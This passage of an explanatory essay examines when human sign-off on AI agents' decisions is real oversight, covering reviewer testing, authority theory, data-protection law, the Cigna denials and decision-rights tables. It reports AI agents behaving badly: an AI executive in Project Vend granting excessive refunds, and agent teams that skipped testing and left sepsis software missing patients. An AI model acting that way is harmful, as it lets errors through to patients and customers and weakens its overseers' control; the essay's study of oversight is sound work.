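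The retailer can also use blind second review, in which another employee decides a sample of cases without seeing the agent's proposal or the first reviewer's decision. This works much better for rejected refunds than for approved ones. A reviewer with a 60% catch rate rejects about 22 refunds a day, and nearly ten of those are sound, so a second reviewer will soon find wrongful rejections. The same reviewer approves about 978, of which eight are wrong. A random sample of 100 approvals would contain fewer than one error on average, so the retailer needs planted errors as well. It also needs to investigate disagreements, because the second reviewer can be wrong.

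Errors found after review also help measure how well the review works. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests recording whether people discover each defect during review, after review but before release, or after release. If the retailer finds 30 errors during review and 20 more through complaints and audits, its reviewers caught 60% of the known errors. The true catch rate is probably lower, because some errors remain undiscovered.

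### Surveillance and gaming

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring reviewers this way is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge staff instead of supporting them. They propose that a missed planted error should lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. But a reviewer who catches 60% of errors still misses two in every five, so acting on every miss would send good reviewers for retraining almost daily. Five misses in a row are a much better warning sign, because that reviewer would miss all five errors in a given set only about 1% of the time.

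Measures also become less informative once people have a reason to improve their scores, which is known as Goodhart's law. Reviewers with a minimum time per case can leave the screen open while they do something else. If their bonus depends on the catch rate alone, they can reject more cases, so the retailer has to track wrongful rejections too. They can also learn what planted errors look like. Earlier research by Riz à Porta and colleagues found that screeners at one airport thought about a third of the projected images looked unrealistic. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images when the average detection rate approaches 90%.

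Managers also have an incentive to game the measures. A department that wants to show its checkpoint works can plant obvious errors, such as an $8,400 refund for an $84 order, and report a catch rate close to 100%. The retailer should therefore have someone outside the refunds department choose the planted errors. It can tell reviewers that the tests exist, as the airport did, without telling them which cases are tests.

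## When a human signature counts as a human decision

Planted errors show how often reviewers stop bad proposals, but not who made the decision in a particular case. A refused customer, a court, or the employee named in the log may want to know that. The log shows only who clicked "approve", who may not have decided anything.

### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) describe this gap as one between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a company's board but limited control of it. Top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp the projects that divisions propose.

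The gap comes from differences in information. Someone with formal authority can always overrule a subordinate, but has good reason not to if the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same things. An approver who knows nothing about the options would probably do worse by picking one, so they accept the proposal, which gives the subordinate real authority. In this account, uninformed approvers rubber-stamp because it is the best they can do, not because they are lazy.

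By this standard, an employee's signature is a human decision if the employee knew enough to have chosen differently. An informed employee who agrees with the agent has as much real authority as one who overrules it, so you can't tell from the number of rejections whether the signatures are human decisions.

Aghion and Tirole build a model in which an approver and a proposer each try to find out which of several projects is best for them. It uses five quantities:

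- B is the approver's gain if their own preferred project goes ahead.
- α is the proposer's alignment with the approver: the share of B that the approver can expect if the proposer's preferred project goes ahead instead.
- e is the probability that the proposer becomes informed about the projects.
- E is the probability that the approver becomes informed.
- g(E) is what it costs the approver, in time and effort, to reach that probability.

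With probability E, the approver is informed, chooses their preferred project and gains B. Otherwise they depend on the proposer, who is informed with probability e and proposes a project worth αB to the approver on average. If neither is informed, nothing goes ahead. The approver's expected payoff is therefore

EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

Checking a little more replaces an expected gain of eαB with a certain gain of B. The marginal value of checking is the difference, B − eαB, or

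B(1 − eα)

A rational approver keeps checking until a little more would cost more than this.

### Why a better AI gets less checking

An approver has less reason to check an AI the better it serves them. Suppose the AI is always informed (e = 1) and B is 1. If α is 0.6, the marginal value of checking is 0.4. If developers improve the AI until α is 0.95, that value falls to 0.05.

A simple example shows how this could affect results. Suppose there is one right option and one worthless one, and the AI proposes the right one with probability α. Let E be the amount of checking the approver does, and suppose the effort reduces the approver's payoff by E²/4, so the marginal reduction is E/2. The approver then chooses E = 2(1 − α).

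| Alignment (α) | AI proposes the wrong option | Chance that the approver is informed | Wrong option goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 40% | 80% | 8% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 10% | 4.5% |

When alignment rises from 0.6 to 0.75, the AI makes fewer mistakes but more of them get through, because checking falls faster than the error rate. At 0.95 the result is better than at 0.6, but the AI has real authority over 90% of the decisions. A different cost curve could remove the intermediate rise in uncaught mistakes, but the value of checking would still fall as alignment rises.

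The approver is acting reasonably at 0.75, since the effort they save matters more to them than avoiding the extra mistakes. But this assumes that the same person does the checking and bears the losses, whereas at the retailer the employee does the checking and the company loses the money. An employee who cares a quarter as much about the outcome would check a quarter as often, which in this example means 20% of the time at an alignment of 0.6 and 2.5% at 0.95.

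The value of checking also depends on the stakes. If a company trusts its improved AI with decisions worth eight times as much, the marginal value of checking returns to 0.4. Approvers used to signing may not adjust to the higher stakes. They may also be wrong about α, like the participants in the heart-sound trial who had heard that a failing AI was 96% accurate.

The model also leaves out the loss of skill that Bainbridge described. Thomas Smith, in an essay whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026), argues that this loss may follow even if each decision to defer to the AI was rational. In the model's terms, checking starts to take more effort just as it becomes less valuable.

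An uninformed approver still has some power. Aghion and Tirole point out that if one of the options would do harm, the approver can refuse to sign until the proposer discloses enough to rule that option out. The disclosure has to be what they call hard information, which the approver can verify. The delivery record in the courier's own system is hard information, but the agent's statement that it checked the record is soft, so the employee has to take it on trust.

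It also helps to involve the reviewer early. Aghion and Tirole note that external members of a thesis jury usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only when they receive it. An employee who first hears of a case when the AI's proposal appears, and who has hundreds more to review, is in much the same position.

### Foss's three conditions

The organisational economist Nicolai Foss applied this distinction to AI agents in an essay of 7 November 2026, "The Illusion of 'a Human in the Loop'?". According to *The Human-in-the-Loop Illusion* (Heil, 2026), Foss was responding to the experiment in which analysts sided with an agent's randomly assigned preferences 86% of the time. He is mainly interested in how an agent can strongly influence a decision without formally making it. He doesn't treat the 86% figure as typical, and he accepts that deferring to an AI can improve a decision.

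Foss cautions that AI agents aren't subordinates with incentives in the usual sense. This removes one of the main benefits of delegation. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an approver who checks less loses some control but encourages subordinates to show more initiative, because they can expect to get their way. If the retailer reviews its refund agent's decisions less closely, it saves time and gives up some control, but the agent won't investigate more thoroughly in return.

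Foss considers oversight real only when the reviewer has expertise, independent judgement and effective authority. A reviewer with expertise knows what would make a recommendation questionable. One with independent judgement considers alternatives instead of adopting the AI's framing. One with effective authority has time, access to information and freedom from pressures that make approval automatic.

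Independence is the easiest of these to mistake for something else. Heil describes a workshop where users of Microsoft's Copilot checked that an answer had sources, but not whether anyone had updated those sources in 2026, which nobody had. Their check wasn't independent because they let the AI's answer determine what to check.

An officer who signs 300 AI-proposed denials an hour has 12 seconds for each. The officer may have 20 years of experience and the right to reverse any denial, but can't read a file in that time, let alone consider what the AI left out. The officer therefore lacks effective authority, and without it the expertise is of little use.

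Even at this rate, some signatures may reflect real decisions. If the officer spends eight seconds on each of 290 simple cases, more than two minutes remain for each of the other ten, which may be enough for a real decision if something reliably identifies the right ten. Someone may also have made the real decision earlier. Suppose the officer wrote a rule that the agency doesn't pay for a particular test without a specific diagnosis, and the software applies it exactly. The rule is a human decision, and people can question the officer about it. The 300 signatures add nothing to that decision, and the agency shouldn't present them as 300 individual judgements.

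People can also have the knowledge to make a decision but lack the power to make it. Guillaud (2026), in *De la pantomime du contrôle humain*, retells a story from the researcher Antonio Aloisi, who was on the waiting list for a flight that an airline's algorithm had overbooked. Airport staff could see the passengers and hear their circumstances, but they gave the two free seats to the first two people on the list because the procedure left them almost no other choice. The staff lacked both formal and real authority.

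Smith describes a subtler form of pressure, in which institutions require a justification only from people who depart from the machine's recommendation. McClune (2026), in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, complains that workplaces penalise the person who overrides the system, even though the law requires such a person.

In Foss's other example, three departments recommend the same investment after using the same AI. Each manager may have read the analysis carefully and had full power to reject it, but Foss points out that their approvals aren't necessarily independent evaluations.

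The difference can be large. Suppose half of all such investments are good, and an evaluation recommends 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. One recommendation makes the odds 4 to 1 that the investment is good, a probability of 80%. Three independent recommendations make the odds 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or about 98.5%. If the departments merely repeat one AI's conclusion, the probability is still only 80%, but the company may well act as though it were 98.5% because three departments signed.

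Departments usually add something of their own, so the true figure probably lies between those two. The company could find out where by having one department do its analysis without the AI, or with different starting assumptions. Foss suggests that an AI that presents competing approaches, with the assumptions behind each, may support judgement better than one that makes a single persuasive recommendation.

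### What the law expects of the reviewer

Several laws treat a decision about someone differently if a human took a real part in making it, so lawmakers and courts have had to define what counts as a real part.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Under the first two exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

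Companies can try to get around the word "solely" by adding a person at the end of the process. European data protection authorities try to prevent this. Under their guidance, someone who routinely applies the machine's result without any actual influence on it doesn't count. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would lack legal protection, because the lender couldn't explain the score and Article 22 wouldn't cover the agency,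 which could.

This is close to a legal version of real authority. The lender had the right to decide, but according to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. However, a high rate of agreement doesn't show whether the lender had checked the scores, and the ruling doesn't define "strongly".

The UK has replaced Article 22 in its version of the GDPR. Under Article 22A, in force since February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. Article 22B restricts automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Article 22C allows most others, as long as the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest it. Article 22D lets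 a minister specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

British companies therefore have less need to pretend that a human made a decision, since they can often automate openly. But they still have some incentive to pretend, because the safeguards in Article 22C don't apply if the human involvement counts as meaningful. If a rubber-stamped decision passes that test, the customer could lose the right to have a person review the case properly.

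Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights said in its report of 14 September 2026, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). The committee wants the reviewer to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

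The committee's standard of independence is so demanding that many of the analysts who worked with Anthropic's opinionated agent would probably fail it. If courts adopted the standard, organisations would need evidence of what reviewers do when the AI is wrong. The committee's report only makes recommendations to the government, so it doesn't change the law.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, but it doesn't define when a decision is human. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or stop the system where appropriate. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. These requirements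 were originally due to apply in August 2026, but McClune gives December 2027 as the date by which most global companies will have to comply.

According to Universiteit Leiden (2026), the legal scholar Melanie Fink organises Article 14's requirements around the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment. These resemble Foss's conditions, except that Foss treats independent judgement as a separate requirement. Article 14 comes closest to this when it addresses awareness of automation bias, but being aware of a bias doesn't remove it. For some uses of remote biometric identification, the Act also requires at least two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate verification matters here for the same reason it would matter to the three departments.

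Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that Article 14 focuses too much on the relationship between one person and one system. Professionals develop their judgement partly by consulting and disagreeing with each other, and an AI that sounds certain may discourage them from asking a colleague. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49% more often than people did. A reviewer who asks a chatbot for a second opinion may therefore hear less disagreement than they would from a colleague.

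California has the most concrete definition of human involvement. Its privacy agency's rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, employment and healthcare. To claim human involvement, a business needs a person who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Businesses already using the technology this way have until January 2027 to comply.

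The signature of the officer who signs 300 denials an hour would probably not count as a human decision under most of these rules, assuming the denials significantly affect people and no exemption applies.

| Rule | Likely result for the officer |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The decision is solely automated, because the officer has no actual influence on it |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | There is no meaningful human involvement, so the safeguards apply |
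| Joint Committee's standard (not law) | The officer has no time to form an independent view |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The software could comply if it supports oversight, but the employer would fall short on support |
| California's privacy rules | The officer has authority, but doesn't analyse the output or other information |

These laws would do little about the retailer's $84 refunds, which are unlikely to count as significant decisions. No rule in the table sets a minimum review time or catch rate. Arthur Sidney's abstract, in Legal Theory Blog's *Sidney on Who Can Stop the Machine?* (2026), adds that the responsible person or body must keep the ability to intervene as systems and suppliers change, which these definitions mostly don't require. For example, a reviewer with real authority could lose it when a software update hides the evidence behind an extra screen.

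### The Cigna claims

In March 2023, ProPublica reported on how Cigna, a large American health insurer, handled some of its claims. Software called PXDX checked whether Cigna accepted the patient's diagnosis as a reason for the test or procedure. If it didn't, the claim went to a company doctor, who could sign off denials in batches without opening the patients' files. ProPublica found that over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

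That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time. The hypothetical officer, with 12 seconds per case, would have needed 1,000 hours for the same claims.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PXDX was a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that it helped pay doctors faster for routine procedures. It also said that PXDX didn't stop anyone from getting care, because the reviews took place after treatment. The last point is true, but a patient can still end up with the bill.

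The defence would be stronger if Cigna had presented the denials as the output of a rule, because a doctor's signature on each one suggests that a doctor considered the patient. Doctors can reasonably decide in advance that a certain test is unnecessary for a certain diagnosis, and software can apply that rule more consistently than people can. If Cigna had presented the denials that way, patients could have argued about the rule or whether it fitted their case.

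Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. They argued that their plans promised them a decision by a medical director, and that approving denials in batches broke that promise. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed. At that stage a judge decides only whether the allegations would support a claim if true, so the ruling didn't establish what Cigna's doctors had done.

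Since January 2025, California law has barred health insurers from letting software alone refuse care as medically unnecessary. A physician or another qualified health professional must make that decision. The law gives that person formal authority, but whether they also have real authority depends on how many cases arrive in an hour and what information they see, as it did at Cigna.

### Whether oversight rules make matters worse

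Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that a requirement for human oversight might do harm even if everyone obeys it. He reviewed 41 policies and, by Crick's summary, found that they often assume people can perform oversight that the evidence suggests they can't perform reliably. The policies may therefore give false reassurance about flawed or controversial systems.

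If people can't catch the algorithm's errors, their review doesn't protect anyone, but officials and the public who believe it does will accept algorithms they would otherwise have rejected. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* raises the same concern with an imaginary town where two hospitals use the same AI to draw up treatment plans. One automates the plans fully, and the other has a doctor sign them. Patients might well prefer the second hospital, but if the doctor never changes anything, they would get the same treatment with more confidence in it.

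Green would put the burden of proof on the government agency. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to justify that choice and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. The agency in the 300-denial example would have to show how often its officer catches errors. If it couldn't, it would have to justify the algorithm on other grounds or give it up.

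The evidence on human reviewers isn't all negative. Hotline workers in Allegheny County, for example, spotted many of the wrong scores. This weakens the general claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but it is consistent with a rule that each agency must test its own reviewers.

Another reply is that review has purposes besides catching errors, such as giving the affected person a hearing. Crick cites Crootof and colleagues' *Humans in the Loop* (2023), which also lists justifying decisions and slowing the process down. But the officer with 12 seconds does none of this either. An agency that relies on this reply should name the role it has in mind and check that someone performs it.

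In *Humans Out of the Loop*, Himmelreich (2026) starts from a similar view of human ability but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. People using decision-support systems mistake difficult cases for easy ones, so they follow the AI's advice less when it would help most. Himmelreich concludes that decision-makers who recognise this limitation should commit in advance to deferring to the AI.

Green and Himmelreich agree that a poor reviewer adds little but disagree about what to do next. If the AI is good enough to be trusted alone, Himmelreich's proposal is at least more honest than a signature, because the commitment is a human decision that somebody can defend or criticise. If it isn't, removing the reviewer ends the false reassurance but still leaves people with a bad algorithm. A commitment to defer also needs conditions that end it. Odysseus knew how long the danger would last, but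 someone who promised to follow the AI in the heart-sound trial would have followed it through the last ten recordings, where it was wrong every time.

### Who takes the blame

An empty signature can also hurt the person who gives it. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human operator absorbs the moral and legal responsibility, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

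A fatal crash in Arizona supports the idea but also shows its limits. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, while a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber wasn't criminally liable. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at a phone, so at least some of the blame was deserved. But they also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that comes from watching a car drive itself.

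The retailer could do the same thing on a smaller scale. If a forged photograph costs it $5,000, a manager who wants to close the matter quickly could blame the employee who clicked "approve". The log records that employee's name, but not that they had 29 seconds and couldn't enlarge the photograph.

The usual argument for holding approvers responsible is that it makes them careful, and it can if they are reasonably able to check more. In Aghion and Tirole's model, blame raises the approver's personal stake in the outcome, which makes checking more worthwhile. The officer with 12 seconds can't check more, whatever the penalty, and will probably respond by rejecting more proposals, passing more cases to colleagues or looking for another job. Punishing the manager who set the quota of 300 would have more effect.

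Someone should still be responsible. Crick describes a principle from the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven that a system's behaviour should be traceable to people who understand their role and can bear responsibility for the consequences. At the retailer, the employee could be responsible for a refund they had the time and evidence to assess, and the manager for the length of the queue. Each would need to know this beforehand and hold a decision right that matches the responsibility.

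## Assigning decision rights between people and AI

An organisation can match responsibilities to decision rights with a decision architecture, which is an explicit and enforced assignment of decision rights, with rules for passing cases on and for changing the assignment. It can include checkpoints, but it also covers the steps before and after approval and the decisions that never reach a checkpoint.

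People use the term "decision architecture" loosely. OpenExO's *Decision Architecture* sorts decisions by how easily an organisation can undo them, which helps in assigning decision rights but doesn't establish who should hold them. *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses "decision-centric architecture" for the design of an AI system. The paper leaves to future research how organisations determine which decisions the AI may take alone, which need approval, and which nobody should take yet because there is too little evidence.

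Decision architecture differs from choice architecture, which is the way a system arranges the options a person chooses from. MIT Sloan's *What is intelligent choice architecture?* describes a version in which AI creates, ranks and presents the options. If the retailer's refund screen opens with "approve" already selected, that choice architecture influences which button the employee presses. The decision architecture determines whether the employee may approve the refund.

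*HADA* (2025) describes a software architecture that arranges software agents around a tool that decides on loans. It includes a RACI matrix, a common list of who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each activity. Such a list might name the retailer's refunds manager as "accountable" but leave out whether the manager can stop a payment, who acts when the manager is on holiday, or who may change the arrangement.

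### Four steps in a decision

In a large company, the people who make decisions mostly don't own the business, so their mistakes cost someone else money. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, asked how such organisations survive. They divided a decision into four steps:

- Initiation is proposing what to do.
- Ratification is choosing which proposals go ahead.
- Implementation is carrying them out.
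- Monitoring is measuring how well the decision-makers did, and rewarding them accordingly.

The same people usually initiate and implement a decision, so Fama and Jensen group those steps as decision management. They call ratification and monitoring decision control. They argue that if managers don't bear the losses from their decisions, someone else should have decision control. Auditors apply the same idea when they advise that whoever sends out a company's bills shouldn't also receive or record the payments.

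The refund agent proposes and pays refunds but bears none of the loss from a bad one, so by this argument someone else should approve and monitor them. A checkpoint assigns only ratification, the approval step. The retailer could have an employee approve every refund and still have nobody responsible for finding out whether the approved refunds were right. If managers rely on the agent's weekly summary for this, the agent is in effect monitoring itself.

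Ratification also takes more work than monitoring. To approve refunds, someone has to look at each case in advance and learn enough to judge it, and Fama and Jensen stress that such detailed knowledge can be expensive to pass on. Someone monitoring refunds can check just a sample. If refunds are small and the retailer can afford the mistakes, it can stop approving each one and keep control through monitoring. This wouldn't work for a decision where one mistake could ruin the company, because monitoring would catch the mistake too late.

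Separating the steps isn't always worthwhile. When one or a few people have all the relevant knowledge, as in many small businesses, Fama and Jensen expect them to manage and control decisions and to own most of the business. A shopkeeper who uses an AI to draft refunds can sensibly approve and pay them herself, since any money lost is hers.

Fama and Jensen draw their evidence from the kinds of organisation that have survived, and their explanation depends partly on human ambition. For instance, outside directors want a reputation for controlling decisions well. The theory therefore gives a good reason not to let an AI agent control its own decisions, but little reason to expect another AI agent to control them better.

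Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small office shop where an AI shopkeeper had been giving too many discounts. Anthropic added an AI chief executive to set targets and approve the shopkeeper's financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive tripled the number of refunds and granted requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic concluded that they shared many blind spots. Other things about the shop changed too, so this is only an anecdote, but it suggests that giving two agents different job titles doesn't make one an independent check on the other.

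### MIT's AI Decision Matrix

Fama and Jensen's steps don't cover which decisions a company should give to AI. In *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a briefing from the Center for Information Systems Research at MIT (MIT CISR), Sebastian, Weill and colleagues (2026) propose an "AI Decision Matrix" that sorts decisions by ambiguity and risk. Ambiguity is low if the data clearly determine the answer, and high if several interpretations are reasonable. Risk is low if a mistake would have little impact and the company could reverse it, and high if a mistake would cause significant financial, operational or reputational damage.

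The rights to frame, act and learn are assigned separately for each type of decision. Framing means defining the problem, the constraints and what counts as success. Acting covers everything from gathering information to authorising and carrying out the decision. Learning means monitoring the results, being accountable for them and improving the process. The examples below come from One New Zealand, a telecommunications company that was running more than fifty AI agents in early 2026.

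| Type of decision | Ambiguity | Risk | Who frames | Who acts | Who learns | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Low | Low | People, in advance | AI | AI, while a person watches for patterns | Selecting customers for a marketing campaign |
| Consequential | Low | High | People, who set limits | AI, while people handle exceptions | A named person who owns the risk | Upgrading a customer's plan |
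| Exploratory | High | Low | People and AI together | AI, while people monitor | The people using the AI | Drafting ideas for a campaign |
| Strategic | High | High | Executives | People, with AI support | Executives | Balancing demand and capacity in the network |

The matrix doesn't require a person to approve high-risk decisions, although many companies would want this. Leaders at One New Zealand decided that the company must never get a price wrong for a customer, and they used this constraint to choose which customer-service decisions to automate and which needed a person. AI agents now resolve more than 60% of customer questions in the company's app. The company judged that having a person respond to every question would slow the service without necessarily improving it. By this reasoning, a high-risk decision with a clear right answer mainly needs a good rule, and human judgement is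 more useful where the answer is unclear.

Fifteen agents analyse data about the network, and an AI supervisor recommends how to manage power. People lead the decision because the answer is unclear and involves trade-offs between reliability, cost and customers' experience.

Practice doesn't always match the matrix. Selecting customers for a campaign counts as routine, but One New Zealand's marketers still review each selection before using it. Sebastian and colleagues report that many companies keep people closely involved like this while gaining confidence in an agent.

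One New Zealand also requires every agent to have a named business owner who is accountable for its results. For example, the chief financial officer owned an agent that reconciles financial records, while a finance leader in the AI team managed it day to day.

The matrix is based on 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine companies in telecommunications, financial services, manufacturing and law. It describes how those executives say their companies work and doesn't test whether the arrangements lead to better decisions. Sebastian and colleagues predict that companies that assign decision rights well will move faster and reduce risk. The matrix's "act" category covers proposing, approving and carrying out a decision, whereas Fama and Jensen wanted approval kept separate from the other two.

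A company can also assign decisions according to what AI does well. *Cognitive Reapportionment and the Art of Letting Go* (Konsynski, Kathuria and Karhade, 2024) proposes letting machines draw conclusions from rules and find patterns in data. People would keep finding plausible explanations for incomplete evidence, which Konsynski and colleagues thought people did better. A company that divides work this way has to reassign decisions whenever AI improves. Labels based on ambiguity and risk should last longer, because these depend more on the decision than on the AI.

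### Leaving authority with a person to keep them working

Neither method considers how people's behaviour changes when they gain or lose a decision right. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Aghion and Tirole's model of formal and real authority to study this. It shows why a company might leave a decision with an employee even if the AI predicts well. An employee who expects the AI to decide has less reason to investigate, so when the AI can't find an answer, the employee probably won't have one either.

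In their model, the AI finds the company's best option with probability E, at no extra cost. The employee finds their own favourite option with probability e, which takes effort. Whoever has authority chooses the option they found, or accepts the other's suggestion if they found nothing. The employee gains b if their favourite goes ahead, but only a share β of that if the AI's choice does. The marginal value of effort to the employee is

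b(1 − Eβ) with authority, and

b(1 − E) without it.

Without authority, the employee's work matters only when the AI finds nothing, whereas having authority also lets the employee use that work to replace the AI's choice with one they prefer. The work is therefore more valuable with authority, as long as β is less than 1.

Suppose the retailer must decide what to offer a business customer after a string of failed deliveries. The best offer is worth $100 to the retailer, and the AI finds it 80% of the time. The employee's favourite offer is worth $90 to the retailer. Let b = 0.75 and β = 0.25. Effort e costs the employee e²/2, so the employee chooses e equal to the marginal value of effort.

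| Who has authority | Chance that the employee finds an offer | Expected value to the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | 60% | $86.00 |
| AI | 15% | $82.70 |
| AI, if the employee tried just as hard | 60% | $90.80 |

Leaving authority with the employee is worth $3.30 more than letting the AI decide, because the employee's effort depends on having authority. This advantage disappears once the AI finds the best offer more than about 88% of the time. If effort didn't depend on authority, the retailer should let the AI decide.

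The argument also depends on the employee caring which option is chosen. If β were 1, the employee would be equally happy with the AI's choice, having authority would add no motivation, and the retailer should let the AI decide. This probably applies to most $84 refunds, since few employees prefer one answer. It is less likely to apply to a doctor choosing a treatment.

In the basic model, the AI either finds the best option or offers nothing. A real AI agent can also be confidently wrong, which gives the company another reason to want an employee who investigates.

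Athey and colleagues also show that a company might prefer a less reliable AI, or one whose suggestions its employees dislike, because the employees would then work harder. But in the retailer example, a more reliable AI always helps the retailer when the employee has authority, so this isn't a general reason to choose a less reliable AI.

An experiment by Dell'Acqua supports the claim about effort. According to Innovation Growth Lab, 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 résumés, and some of them received AI recommendations of randomly varied quality. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and judged applications less accurately than those with the worse AI. But Dell'Acqua varied the AI's quality, not who had authority, so the experiment doesn't show that people work harder when they have the final say. Claude Code's users approved almost every command even though they had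 the final say.

### Decision rights for the refund agent

The retailer needs something more specific than a matrix. *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier* (Holmström, 2026) proposes a "delegation contract", an internal record of what an AI agent may do in one workflow. In Holmström's example, an agent that handles billing questions may send standard replies about invoices but may not waive a fee. The contract lists the records the agent must consult before it replies, and gives the workflow's owner and a risk or compliance reviewer the power to suspend it. Holmström stresses the difference between capability and authority, since a company may know that an agent writes good replies without having decided to let it send them.

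The table below does something similar for refunds, with a separate row for each right. The dollar limits are only illustrations.

| Right | Refunds up to $100 | Refunds over $100 | Suspected fraud | Changes to refund policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frames | Refunds manager, in the written policy | Refunds manager, in the written policy | Head of fraud, who defines the warning signs | Finance director |
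| Proposes | AI agent | AI agent | AI agent or any employee | Refunds manager |
| Approves | Payment software, using the policy's rules | Employee up to $500, refunds manager above that | Fraud investigator | Finance director |
| Carries out | AI agent | AI agent | Fraud investigator | Head of software |
| Monitors | Internal auditor, by sample | Internal auditor, with planted errors | Internal auditor, including cases the investigator cleared | Internal auditor |
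| Can stop | Any refunds employee | Any refunds employee | Head of fraud or customer service manager | Finance director or internal auditor |
| Hears appeals | A refunds employee | Customer service manager | Customer service manager | Chief executive |
| May change the rule | Finance director | Finance director | Finance director | Chief executive |

The AI agent only proposes refunds and carries them out. For small refunds, the finance director approves the policy once, software enforces it, and the auditor checks a sample afterwards, so no person approves each payment. The refunds manager writes the policy and approves the largest refunds, so somebody else has to monitor the policy and those approvals.

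A retailer can let more people stop refunds than approve them. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) points out that a critic may identify a problem without having the authority to stop the workflow. An employee who notices the same photograph in ten claims should be able to halt payments without first finding a manager. A mistaken halt delays some refunds by an hour, but waiting for permission could cost the retailer much more. The manager can then decide whether to restart the agent.

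Appeals go to someone who didn't make the original decision. For small refunds, the appeal may be the first time a person looks at the claim, so the employee handling it needs to see the customer's evidence as well as the AI agent's summary. Someone accused of fraud can appeal to a manager outside the fraud team.

The agent has no decision rights over refund policy, although the refunds manager may ask it for figures. If the agent defined the problem and chose the measure of success, those choices might largely determine the finance director's answer, as similar choices seem to have done in the farming-cooperative experiment. The finance director should therefore set out the question and the options before anyone consults the agent.

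### Giving each duty one owner

Several people can safely share the right to stop refunds, because any one of them can use it alone. Sharing a duty such as monitoring is riskier, because each person may assume someone else is doing it. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in teams of AI agents, which is relevant if the retailer splits refunds between several agents.

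In one task, agents had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient or less. Catching 95% of the cases in the test would cost at least $1,445 a patient, so the agents had to choose between the safety target and the cost limit.

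Either one agent did all the work, or a project-manager agent divided it among eight coding agents running on the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the remaining two.

Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished software on real data, and less likely to try to fix it when they saw that it missed patients. When Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for whether any agent had tested the software, noticed harm and attempted a fix, the average gap shrank by 84%. They didn't assign these behaviours at random, so the adjustment supports their explanation but doesn't prove it.

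They then tried different ways of organising the team. In one, the project manager named a coding agent as safety lead, who was responsible for the whole system's safety and could change any file. In another, the project manager wrote a document of safety requirements before dividing up the work. They also tested a second task, recommending popular news articles while avoiding misinformation. The table shows the average improvement in safety over an ordinary team, in percentage points.

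| Arrangement | Sepsis software | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
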